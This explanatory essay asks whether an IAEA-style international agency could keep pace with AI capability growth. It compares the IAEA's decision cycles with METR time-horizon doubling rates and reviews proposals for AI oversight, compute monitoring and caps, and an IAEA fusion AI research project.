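# Can an agency like the IAEA keep pace with AI?

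## The IAEA and the speed of AI progress

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Its powers still come from its founding treaty, the Statute, which entered into force on 29 July 1957, and from further agreements that individual states sign. It can therefore gain new powers only if states consent.

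People who want an international authority over artificial intelligence (AI) often point to the IAEA as a model. One common doubt is that such an authority would be too slow. The IAEA works in cycles of months and years, while one prominent measure of AI capability now doubles in under four months. Whether an AI authority could keep up depends on how long its cycles take and how fast the particular thing it monitors changes.

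### What the IAEA does and who decides

The agency's work includes research and technical help. It runs laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, delivers equipment such as cancer-care machines, and organises coordinated research projects. According to an IAEA (2019) factsheet, 10 to 15 institutions typically work together on each project for three to five years. In 2024 its technical cooperation programme supported 151 countries and territories.

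The agency also writes safety standards for reactors, radiation sources, transport and waste. States decide whether to put these standards into national law, but the agency can measure a state's conduct against them. It analyses water samples at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, for instance, to check that discharges stay within international safety standards.

The IAEA's best-known work, and the part that most proposals for AI refer to, is safeguards, which involve accounting for, monitoring and inspecting nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2024*, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force. Of these, 143 had also accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model text that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency cannot impose the protocol on the other 48. During 2024 inspectors carried out more than 3,150 verification activities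 in the field, at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. Their timetable depends partly on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material it holds.

Two bodies of member states set policy. The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, usually meets once a year. It admits new members, adopts the budget and passes resolutions on the agency's work. The Board of Governors, with 35 member states, oversees operations. It generally meets five times a year, and more often if needed. The secretariat, under Director General Rafael Mariano Grossi, carries out inspections, drafts documents and manages projects day to day.

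In June 2024 the IAEA's Board recommended a budget update for 2025, and in September the General Conference adopted the appropriations. Reports follow a similar path. According to an IAEA paper for the 2025 conference, the secretariat sent the Board its draft *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* in March 2025, prepared a final version in light of the Board's discussion, and provided it to the General Conference. The conference opened on 15 September, according to NEI Magazine's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*. The review covers trends and activities in 2024, so the full membership met to consider it more than eight months after that year ended, a delay that is seldom a problem for reactor safety.

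The IAEA is moderate in size for a global regulator. At the end of 2024 it had 180 member states and 2,562 staff. Its regular budget for 2024 was about €432 million, and it spent another €150 million from contributions outside that budget. It was running 128 coordinated research projects, up from 121 in 2018.

### How fast AI capability is growing

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, publishes the most widely cited measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task that would take a professional two hours. The hours describe the task's difficulty, so the model itself may need much less time.

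METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the staff arrive at the number. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR's original curve is

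log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and METR estimates α and β for each model. At p = ½ the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A few months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raised the possibility that the doubling time had dropped to four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder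 set of tasks.

As a rough check on these figures, the increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. The task sets differ, so the figures shouldn't be expected to match exactly, but they agree in order of magnitude. If the seven-month trend had continued from March 2025, the best models would have reached only about six hours by November 2026.

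Even people close to the data underestimated the pace. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that by early March METR had already put a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too low. The estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. A harder set followed six months later. METR fell behind the models even though it is a small organisation that needs no state's consent to act.

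### What the time horizon leaves out

The tasks are mostly software work. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can score the answers. The human times come from people with little background in the project, who are closer to new hires than to experienced colleagues. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work, and that models do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the result as a whole.

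METR's November 2026 update added some less tidy tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers judged none of them useful, although the newest models came close to the standard, which every model had clearly missed a year before. There are few such tasks so far. Most of the figures for how long the new set's tasks take people are also estimates, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

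The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on how well their models do the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These ratios depend on a conversion from a separate capability index, and Naam concedes that critics have questioned the conversion. Still, it is unlikely to explain gaps this large on its own.

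Whether an agency can keep up, however, depends less on the length of the horizons than on how fast they grow. If every horizon on METR's chart were 40 times too long, the doubling time would be the same. The evidence for METR's doubling time is also better than the evidence for its horizon lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant. The reanalysis did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself.

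The growth rate on tasks with checkable answers may also not apply to other work. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, but that work dates from 2025. It therefore makes sense to use two doubling times, 3.6 months for the current pace on checkable tasks and seven months as a slower case.

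Doubling the horizon also does not mean doubling general ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

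### Growth during one cycle

Cycle length is the time a body needs to go once from a question to a usable result, such as a report, an inspection finding or a changed rule. If some quantity doubles every D months and a cycle lasts T months, the quantity doubles T/D times before the result is ready:

growth during one cycle = 2^(T/D) = 2^(cycle length / doubling time)

Over a five-year project, a doubling time of 3.6 months produces 16.7 doublings, or growth of about 100,000-fold. A doubling time of seven months produces 8.6 doublings, or growth of about 380-fold.

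| Cycle length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 years | about 1,000-fold | about 35-fold |
| 5 years | about 100,000-fold | about 380-fold |

The one-year row matches an early-2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

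Comparing the table with the IAEA's calendar gives an initial sense of scale. Three months is slightly longer than the average gap between Board meetings, a year is the usual gap between General Conferences, and three to five years is how long a research project lasts. The gap between meetings is only a lower limit on how long a decision takes, because a question can need several meetings.

These numbers illustrate lag but are not a forecast, as the bottom row shows. A 27-hour horizon that grew 100,000-fold would reach about 1,400 years of full-time human work, and no one could time a person on such a task. Growth may well slow before then. The LessWrong analysis expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once the kind of training behind the recent gains takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets, though METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Growth could also speed up again,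 as it has since 2019.

The long rows are also fragile because an error in the doubling time compounds. If the doubling time is wrong by 10%, the most that ErnestScribbler's variants allowed, growth over three months would be between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold, a difference that hardly matters. Over five years, it would be anywhere from about 36,000-fold to about 375,000-fold. An agency can therefore plan around the trend on a quarterly cycle, but on a five-year cycle it cannot predict even roughly what it will face at the end.

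Results also age at different rates. A ranking of the best AI models goes out of date with the models, but a good method for testing them may last for years. The formula gives the lag for a body that collects its data once, at the start, and publishes at the end. A team that updates its data until the final month will lag by less than its full cycle.

The most important point for any comparison with the IAEA is that different parts of AI development move at different speeds. The skill of AI models on software tasks doubles faster than the world's stock of AI chips, and the buildings that house the chips take years to plan and build. Laws change only when enough states agree to change them. The IAEA's General Conference approved an amendment to the agency's own Statute in 1999, and the amendment had still not entered into force in September 2024, when the Conference took a decision on progress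 towards that step.

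## The proposal for an AI agency like the IAEA, and the dispute over its speed

The idea of an IAEA for AI became prominent in May 2023. In the blog post *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably one day need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They proposed that an international authority oversee projects above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards.

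In the same post, the three suggested that the leading projects could agree, with the new organisation's backing, to limit how much AI capability grows each year. Most later proposals called for either an authority that can keep up with AI or a limit on its growth that would make this easier.

### From the 2023 proposal to the calls of 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea of an agency, according to Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures, had called for an international AI safety body that same May. The Pope also supported the idea, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), but nobody had yet worked out in detail what the agency would do.

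Klein and Patrick wrote that the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, continued to support the proposal later that year in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, which warned that governments and international organisations were struggling to keep up with the technology.

The proposal came back in 2026, after Altman had moved away from it. On 2 July he called in the Financial Times for a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum, and did not mention the UN. Four days later, Chesterman and Hall (2026) replied in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* with a plan for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Southampton, had both worked with the UN's advisory body on AI. Their agency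 would collect evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build regulatory capacity and give states a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model. They do not mention inspectors, so their agency resembles the part of the IAEA that writes safety standards and gives technical help, whereas OpenAI's 2023 version resembled the part that runs safeguards.

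Belfield wants an International AI Agency to take on both of the IAEA's tasks, promoting a technology and guarding against its misuse. It would develop safeguards for the most advanced models, monitor and inspect their development, and share research and benefits with states that have little AI of their own.

Some other calls in 2026 were much less specific. In September, Ivonne A-Baki, one of eight candidates to succeed Guterres, called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In the interview as published by Lrytas (*Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026), she named no agency or inspection power and put her hopes in an agreement between the United States and China. The next day, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases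 as global risks that the world has already governed. Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants much as the IAEA inspects nuclear ones.

In November Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He wants independent oversight to back it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

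### Objections to the nuclear model

The best-known critics of an IAEA for AI mostly object to something other than its speed.

Afina and Lewis (2023) responded to OpenAI's proposal within weeks in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. They argued that a nuclear weapon cannot be built without plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium in specific forms, which leave traces that inspectors can measure. AI, by contrast, is software with uses everywhere. Training a model may take a supercomputer, but the finished product is intangible, and anyone can copy it once its developer releases it openly. Afina and Lewis also saw no hard scientific evidence at the time that AI threatened human existence, and warned that moving too fast to control it could do harm. If they are right about detection, a much faster agency would also fail.

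As an alternative, they suggested that an existing body such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) might suit a fast-moving technology, because its World Radiocommunication Conference regularly revises the rules for radio. That conference meets only every three to four years, about the length of an IAEA research project. Regular revision is an advantage over a treaty that nobody can amend, but this schedule is far too slow to keep pace with AI capability.

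Carme Artigas co-chaired the UN advisory body with which Chesterman and Hall worked but, unlike them, opposed a new agency. Burleigh (2024), in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*, reports that Artigas thought existing laws and institutions already covered the issues. She said that the Geneva Convention applies to AI in war and that the World Intellectual Property Organization deals with intellectual property. A new agency would also require a huge reorganisation, which would presumably take time, but her main objection was that it would duplicate existing bodies.

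Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, is also sceptical. In a July 2026 interview with the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, published as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He said the world of algorithms was so complex that it was almost impossible to grasp what was happening in Russia, China and the United States at once, and asked how anyone could take all of that together and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation.

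Grossi rejects the claim that one institution could control the whole field of AI. His doubt is about scope and complexity, and it leaves more room for an international body than the headline suggests. Common criteria are close to the safety standards the IAEA writes, and to what Chesterman and Hall proposed the day before the interview appeared.

The academic literature has a similar balance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the usual criticisms of the comparison. Critics say that AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons, that it is digital and hard to detect, that companies play a large part in developing it, and that experts disagree about its risks. The last criticism listed is that AI develops fast and unpredictably, and Hatz cites only one work for it.

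A treaty-based agency would also need the consent of the countries it inspects. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He said his country would encourage the technology, not rein it in. Without the United States, the agency would have no right to inspect OpenAI, Google or Anthropic on American soil, however efficient its staff.

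The record of existing inspectorates supports treating consent and speed as separate problems. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, compared the IAEA with the OPCW, which can launch a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator within 12 hours of giving notice. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights as a member for breaking the ban on chemical weapons. Stricter measures then failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria and has a veto. Inspectors did not need a new political agreement for each inspection because the treaty had already settled their right of entry, but punishing a state did require one.

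### Watching the hardware

Belfield's answer to the speed problem is for an agency to monitor where companies train the most powerful models, which changes more slowly than the models themselves. The agency would then not have to understand every new model. Training at this scale takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and few companies can afford them. Belfield expected that an international regime would have to deal with only five to ten of the largest companies.

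The plan's rules would apply to models above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Belfield concedes that a threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. They can state its training compute in advance, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before training starts.

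This is also Belfield's reply to Afina and Lewis. He agrees that a trained model is intangible but argues that training one requires expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. The equipment's supply chain is even narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three. The two sides are partly describing different stages, since a training run may be easy to find even if the resulting model is easy to copy. An agency that monitors hardware therefore has to act before the model leaves the data centre.

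Belfield's own figures are mixed on how slowly the hardware changes. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. That is a 10,000-fold increase in four years, or roughly one doubling every three to four months. Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030, which would mean a doubling every six or seven months. The size of the largest training runs has therefore grown about as fast as the time horizons in METR's data.

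At that rate, a fixed compute threshold would quickly become outdated. When Belfield wrote, governments were converging on 10²⁶ FLOP, a level that only the very largest runs would reach. The training run he projected for 2030 would use 2,000 times that much compute. Governments intended to raise the threshold over time so that it would keep covering only a few models, but somebody has to decide on each increase, and each decision takes time. The number of companies and the sites themselves change more slowly. Belfield's 2030 run would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply, and nobody builds or hides a facility like that in a few months.

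Belfield names the conditions under which the plan would lose its appeal. More compute might stop producing better models, or companies might struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Better algorithms might let developers reach the same capability with much less compute, or developers might learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites. The last two would hurt an agency most, because AI would keep advancing while the agency could no longer track it.

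Belfield also acknowledges that such an agency would take years or decades to build. He expects it to grow in steps, from tests by national AI safety institutes, to shared standards agreed at summits, to remote monitoring, and only then to trial inspections of data centres. The IAEA grew in a similar way, with early safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The weakness of a gradual start is that a state can withdraw the national rules beneath a voluntary system much faster than other states can turn that system into a treaty. Belfield meant to build partly on a US executive order that used the 10²⁶ threshold, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, four months after the date on Belfield's paper.

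### Several smaller bodies

Klein and Patrick make the speed objection more directly than the critics of the nuclear model do. They argue that negotiating and ratifying a treaty is painstaking and, for many AI issues, will be impossible in the short and medium term. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, UN agencies and clubs of countries or cities, each with different members and powers.

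For AI, Klein and Patrick divide the work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security. Different groups of states could take these on at different speeds. A small coalition with similar values and enough technical skill can act sooner than a body that includes every state. It can start with non-binding declarations, and existing organisations can gradually adopt the resulting norms. This shortens the cycle in the growth formula by removing its slowest step, the wait for every state to agree.

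Klein and Patrick acknowledge drawbacks to having no institution in charge. Bodies may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. States that dislike one forum can go to another or set up a rival, which is a particular danger between the United States and China. Klein and Patrick cite the governance of cyberspace as a warning of how far fragmentation can go.

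Chesterman and Hall count fragmentation among the problems to solve. Countries already regulate AI in different directions, they write, and many will import rules made elsewhere, with no say in them. But they agree with Klein and Patrick on how to start. Their agency "need not begin as a universal treaty body", because waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. Committed states, scientific institutions and responsible companies could start the work, with middle powers such as Britain, France, India and Japan building momentum. The agency would need the United States and China in the long run but could start without them.

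The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest, and mainly about what happens after a quick start. A coalition can publish standards and compare test results without a treaty, but it is much less clear that it can inspect a company whose government has not joined. Nearly all of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so a coalition of middle powers would gain speed mainly on work that does not require the right to enter a company's premises.

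### Slowing the technology

The proposals so far try to make institutions faster or to give them something slower to watch. A further group would change the speed of AI itself. The formula shows how much slowing this might take. If a body needs T months for one cycle and can cope with capability growing by a factor g in that time, the doubling time D has to be at least

D = T / log₂ g

Suppose an agency works on a one-year cycle and can cope if time horizons double in that time (g = 2). The doubling time would then have to be at least 12 months, more than three times the current 3.6 months. On a three-year cycle it would have to be at least 36 months, so AI would have to progress at a tenth of its present pace. The factor of two is a guess, and an agency might cope with more growth on some tasks than on others. But the calculation gives an idea of how much AI progress would have to slow before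 an agency on the IAEA's schedule could follow capabilities directly.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. Under it, states would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the ban. They would also prepare emergency plans and set up new communication channels. The agency's main job would be the simple one of finding out whether anyone is running a training project above the limit, and it could leave detailed assessment of each new model's capabilities to others.

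A compute cap would not completely stop AI progress, because algorithms would keep improving. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability, developers can train stronger models under the same cap. To keep the cap from loosening in effect, the treaty's members would have to lower it from time to time, and treaty bodies tend to make that kind of decision slowly.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten (2025) proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that development above a compute threshold be allowed only under strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. States would negotiate the treaty once, and technical staff at the institutes, rather than diplomats, would then make the urgent decisions in each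 case. The overseers would have a harder job than under a flat cap, because they would have to judge a model's dangers while its developers were still working on it.

In November 2026 Altman and Brockman returned to the subject with a proposal that needs no treaty. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposal resembles the growth limit in OpenAI's 2023 post, but relies on agreement between companies instead of the backing of an international organisation. A handful of companies could agree much faster than 180 states could, but they could also abandon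 the agreement faster, and each has a commercial reason to do so if it suspects the others of cheating.

Any binding limit also raises the problem of fairness. Hatz recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international organisation would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. States that are behind in AI could make the same objection to a cap that takes effect while American companies are ahead. The United States may be no more willing to accept one, as Trump's speech showed.

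Supporters of limits can answer that they need only a temporary agreement. In a later comparison of the IAEA and the OPCW, Wasil treats constant compliance as unrealistic and says that international agreements should aim to gain time for safety research, possibly 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than delay advanced AI permanently. Even ten years is about 33 doublings at today's rate. A limit that held that long could therefore be very valuable even if it later collapsed, provided that states agreed on it early enough.

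### What Iran suggests about the model

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written in 2025 while bombs were falling on Iran, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew the lesson that keeping pace might not be enough. He likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks the comparison between uranium and computing power is better than many people believe. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, while there are already nine nuclear powers.

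Brundage's agency would need access to the largest data centres and enough credibility for rival states to believe its findings. He argued that the IAEA largely has comparable access and credibility in its own field, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran. That did not prevent the war. Even when good information shows that a state is breaking the rules, other states still have to decide what to do about it.

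Inspections also provide too little information about what Brundage calls the "last mile". The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, because inspectors can detect large-scale enrichment much more easily than an intention to build one. Brundage expects the same problem in AI. Tracking the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models may be feasible, but tracking the top 100 would be much harder, and the top 1,000 harder still. Noticing that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research could be even harder.

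In nuclear policy, "breakout time" is the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at about a year, giving diplomats time to respond. Brundage is unsure how long breakout times for AI would be, but he thinks they could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some small but important change, though the most dangerous activities might still take months. If the short estimates are right, human inspectors would be too slow, and Brundage suggests looking into whether AI systems could do some of the auditing.

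### The facts in dispute

Much of this argument is about values and power, so better evidence will not settle it. But some of it depends on facts that the proposals assume without establishing.

Belfield's plan works only if the most dangerous models keep coming from the largest and most visible training runs. Better algorithms and scattered training could put the same capability within reach of unmonitored sites. It is also unclear how long an agency would have between the first sign of a dangerous project and the point when someone could move the model off-site.

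The argument that treaty bodies are too slow depends on how long they take to use powers that states have already granted, compared with how long they take to get new ones. It also depends on whether states can write a treaty so that its technical limits can change without another round of ratification.

The case for smaller bodies depends on whether expert panels and groups of national institutes have produced usable results on AI sooner than a treaty organisation would, and whether those results were still current when they appeared. The case for a cap depends on whether inspectors could detect a breach in time, and on how often states would have to lower the limit to keep its effect the same.

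## One IAEA research project on AI, from approval to results

The IAEA's Statute already authorises it to encourage and assist research on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, so it can run a research project without waiting for states to sign or ratify anything. A coordinated research project therefore gives an idea of how long the agency takes when it does not need new consent from states.

In one such project, F13022, participants apply AI to nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei to release energy. The project began in August 2022, three and a half months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and should end in November 2027.

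### The stages of a project

The agency develops each project to fit its wider programme, approves it and publishes a call for proposals. According to an IAEA (2019) note to member states, it judges proposals on their technical merit, their fit with the agency's work, and the institution's staff, equipment and earlier research. The agency can also invite institutions it particularly wants. It then informs the governments of the chosen institutions. The published procedure has no stage at which governments negotiate with each other over a project.

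Each institution receives either a contract or an agreement. Contracts paid about €7,000 a year on average in 2019, and the institution usually has to cover part of the cost itself. According to the IAEA's *How to participate* page, contracts generally go to institutes in developing countries or countries in transition. Institutes in developed countries generally get an agreement, which covers only their attendance at the project's meetings. In 2018 the whole programme spent €7.1 million, or roughly €59,000 per active project. With budgets this small, the IAEA is mostly paying laboratories to work together, and they have to fund most of the research themselves.

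Coordination meetings take place about every six to twelve months, according to IAEA (2023) slides on the fusion project. Contract holders also submit a yearly progress report with a proposed work programme for the following year. The IAEA makes the next payment only if its project officer assesses the report positively, and it makes the last payment only after the final report. Participants with unpaid agreements report at each meeting instead.

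This puts a one-year cycle inside the five-year one. The project's objectives stay the same throughout, but a laboratory can propose new methods every year. Before 2016 the agency also renewed the contracts each year. It now generally awards them for the whole project, which saves paperwork but presumably makes it harder to change partners halfway.

After the work ends, the participants write up the results, often in an IAEA technical document. This can add years. A three-year project on pipe failures in water-cooled reactors ended in 2021, and an IAEA (2024) press release set out its results in June 2024, at least about two and a half years later. This is only one project, and its participants may have circulated their findings sooner. But a similar delay after the fusion project would put the agency's final account of it in 2030 or 2031.

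### A quick start and a long middle

The agency approved project F13022 on 5 May 2022, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Accelerating Fusion Research and Development*. The call for proposals closed on 31 July, the project started on 16 August, and the participants first met on 31 October. The agency went from approval to a working international group in less than six months. The other five years are for research, a length the agency chose.

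The project has four work packages:

1. Build a database of experiments and simulations from several machines for magnetic fusion, in which magnets hold the hot fuel in place.
2. Build a similar database for inertial fusion, in which lasers compress the fuel.
3. Find out whether a shared database of images from both kinds of fusion is feasible.
4. Train people, and bring fusion researchers and AI specialists together.

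The full title of the first package refers to real-time prediction and optimisation of fusion machines, but the package's objective is a database and better access to knowledge about AI methods. None of the four packages commits the participants to producing a particular AI model.

The IAEA's 2022 call for proposals explained why data came first. Laboratories stored their data in different ways, which made it hard to check a model against data from more than one machine. Many also hesitated to share their data because of institutional rules, security, intellectual property or the fear that others would publish first.

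By 2026 the group had 22 institutions in 11 countries, including the United States, China, Japan and the United Kingdom. Most of the countries are rich, so most of the institutions probably take part unpaid. A German institute on the 2023 list has left, and a Spanish laboratory has joined.

The first joint product, an open competition organised by the International Telecommunication Union, came fairly soon. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two Chinese institutions shared data from three machines for it. Contestants had to predict disruptions, which are sudden losses of control over the hot fuel that end an experiment and can damage the machine. The organisers planned to announce the finalists on 12 December 2023, a little over 13 months after the first meeting.

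### The Fusion Data Lake

Setting up permanent data sharing has taken much longer. *The IAEA Fusion Data Lake Project* (Gahle and Barbarino, 2026) describes three services that the Fusion Data Lake should offer: a searchable catalogue of experiments around the world, a single point of access to data that laboratories keep on their own servers, and temporary storage for data that isn't hosted on such servers.

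Gahle and Barbarino, who both work at the IAEA, divide the development into three proof-of-concept phases. In the first, the agency connected the catalogue of MAST, a British machine. Users of the test version could find a MAST experiment in the IAEA's catalogue and download it without the data passing through the agency's systems. The second phase adds the catalogues of Japan's Large Helical Device and MIT's Alcator C-Mod. Each arrives by a different technical route, and the developers convert all three to one format. If this works, the agency can add more machines without redesigning the system.

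In slides from September 2025, Gahle and Barbarino (2025) scheduled the second phase to finish in January 2026, but in April it was still nearing completion. By then, more than two-thirds of the project's time had passed. The Data Lake's catalogue covered three machines, and outsiders could not yet use it. Most fusion researchers run their experiments at about ten leading facilities. The third phase will add HL-2A, a Chinese machine, and finish the software so that the first outside users can try it.

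The delay of a few months matters little in a five-year project. The contrast with the 2023 competition is more interesting, because Alcator C-Mod and HL-2A had both already supplied data for it. Three institutions can agree on a one-off exchange fairly easily, but a standing service needs terms of use, a licence for every dataset and rules about who can see what. The Data Lake will have four levels of access, the most open being fully public and the most restricted being limited to individuals approved by the data's owner.

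Experts outside the agency also blame data more than AI for slow progress. Griffin, Wallace and Brown (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes*, an essay published by Google DeepMind. They found plenty of raw experimental data but little that anyone had checked, labelled and released. The Joint European Torus, a large fusion machine in England that closed in 2023, left 40 years of raw data. One interviewee called this data a "stranded asset", and releasing it may need the agreement of all the project's original European partners.

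Griffin and colleagues propose a list of projects that funders could complete within one or two years. They suggest, for example, paying at least five data engineers for two years to extend the open data from MAST to its successor. That would cost far more than €59,000 a year. Google DeepMind has its own fusion team and would benefit from open data, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The proposal suggests that the IAEA's pace is due in large part to limited funding and to the number of owners who must agree.

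### What aged between 2022 and 2026

The project's calendar can be set beside the development of general-purpose AI models over the same period.

| Period | Project F13022 | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2022 | First meeting, 31 October | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 30 November |
| March 2023 | Second meeting, 28–30 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, 14 March |
| March–September 2025 | Scheduled start of the Data Lake's second phase, September | Best time horizon is about 50 minutes, March |
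| March–April 2026 | Second phase nears completion | METR puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | One year left | Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new task set |

METR's seven-month trend implies a time horizon of about three minutes when the group first met. The horizon has since grown about 500-fold, to 27 hours, and the project has a year left. A project to assess the abilities of the best models in 2022 would now be of historical interest only.

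F13022 has held up better because most of its work doesn't depend on which model is best, though its description of AI is dated. The 2022 call listed machine learning, including deep learning and reinforcement learning, and machine reasoning, including planning and search, but did not mention language models. Four years later, Gahle and Barbarino named them as tools for analysing experiment logs. According to Griffin and colleagues, fusion scientists also ask language models to check their experimental plans, and scientists in general are keen users of AI coding agents.

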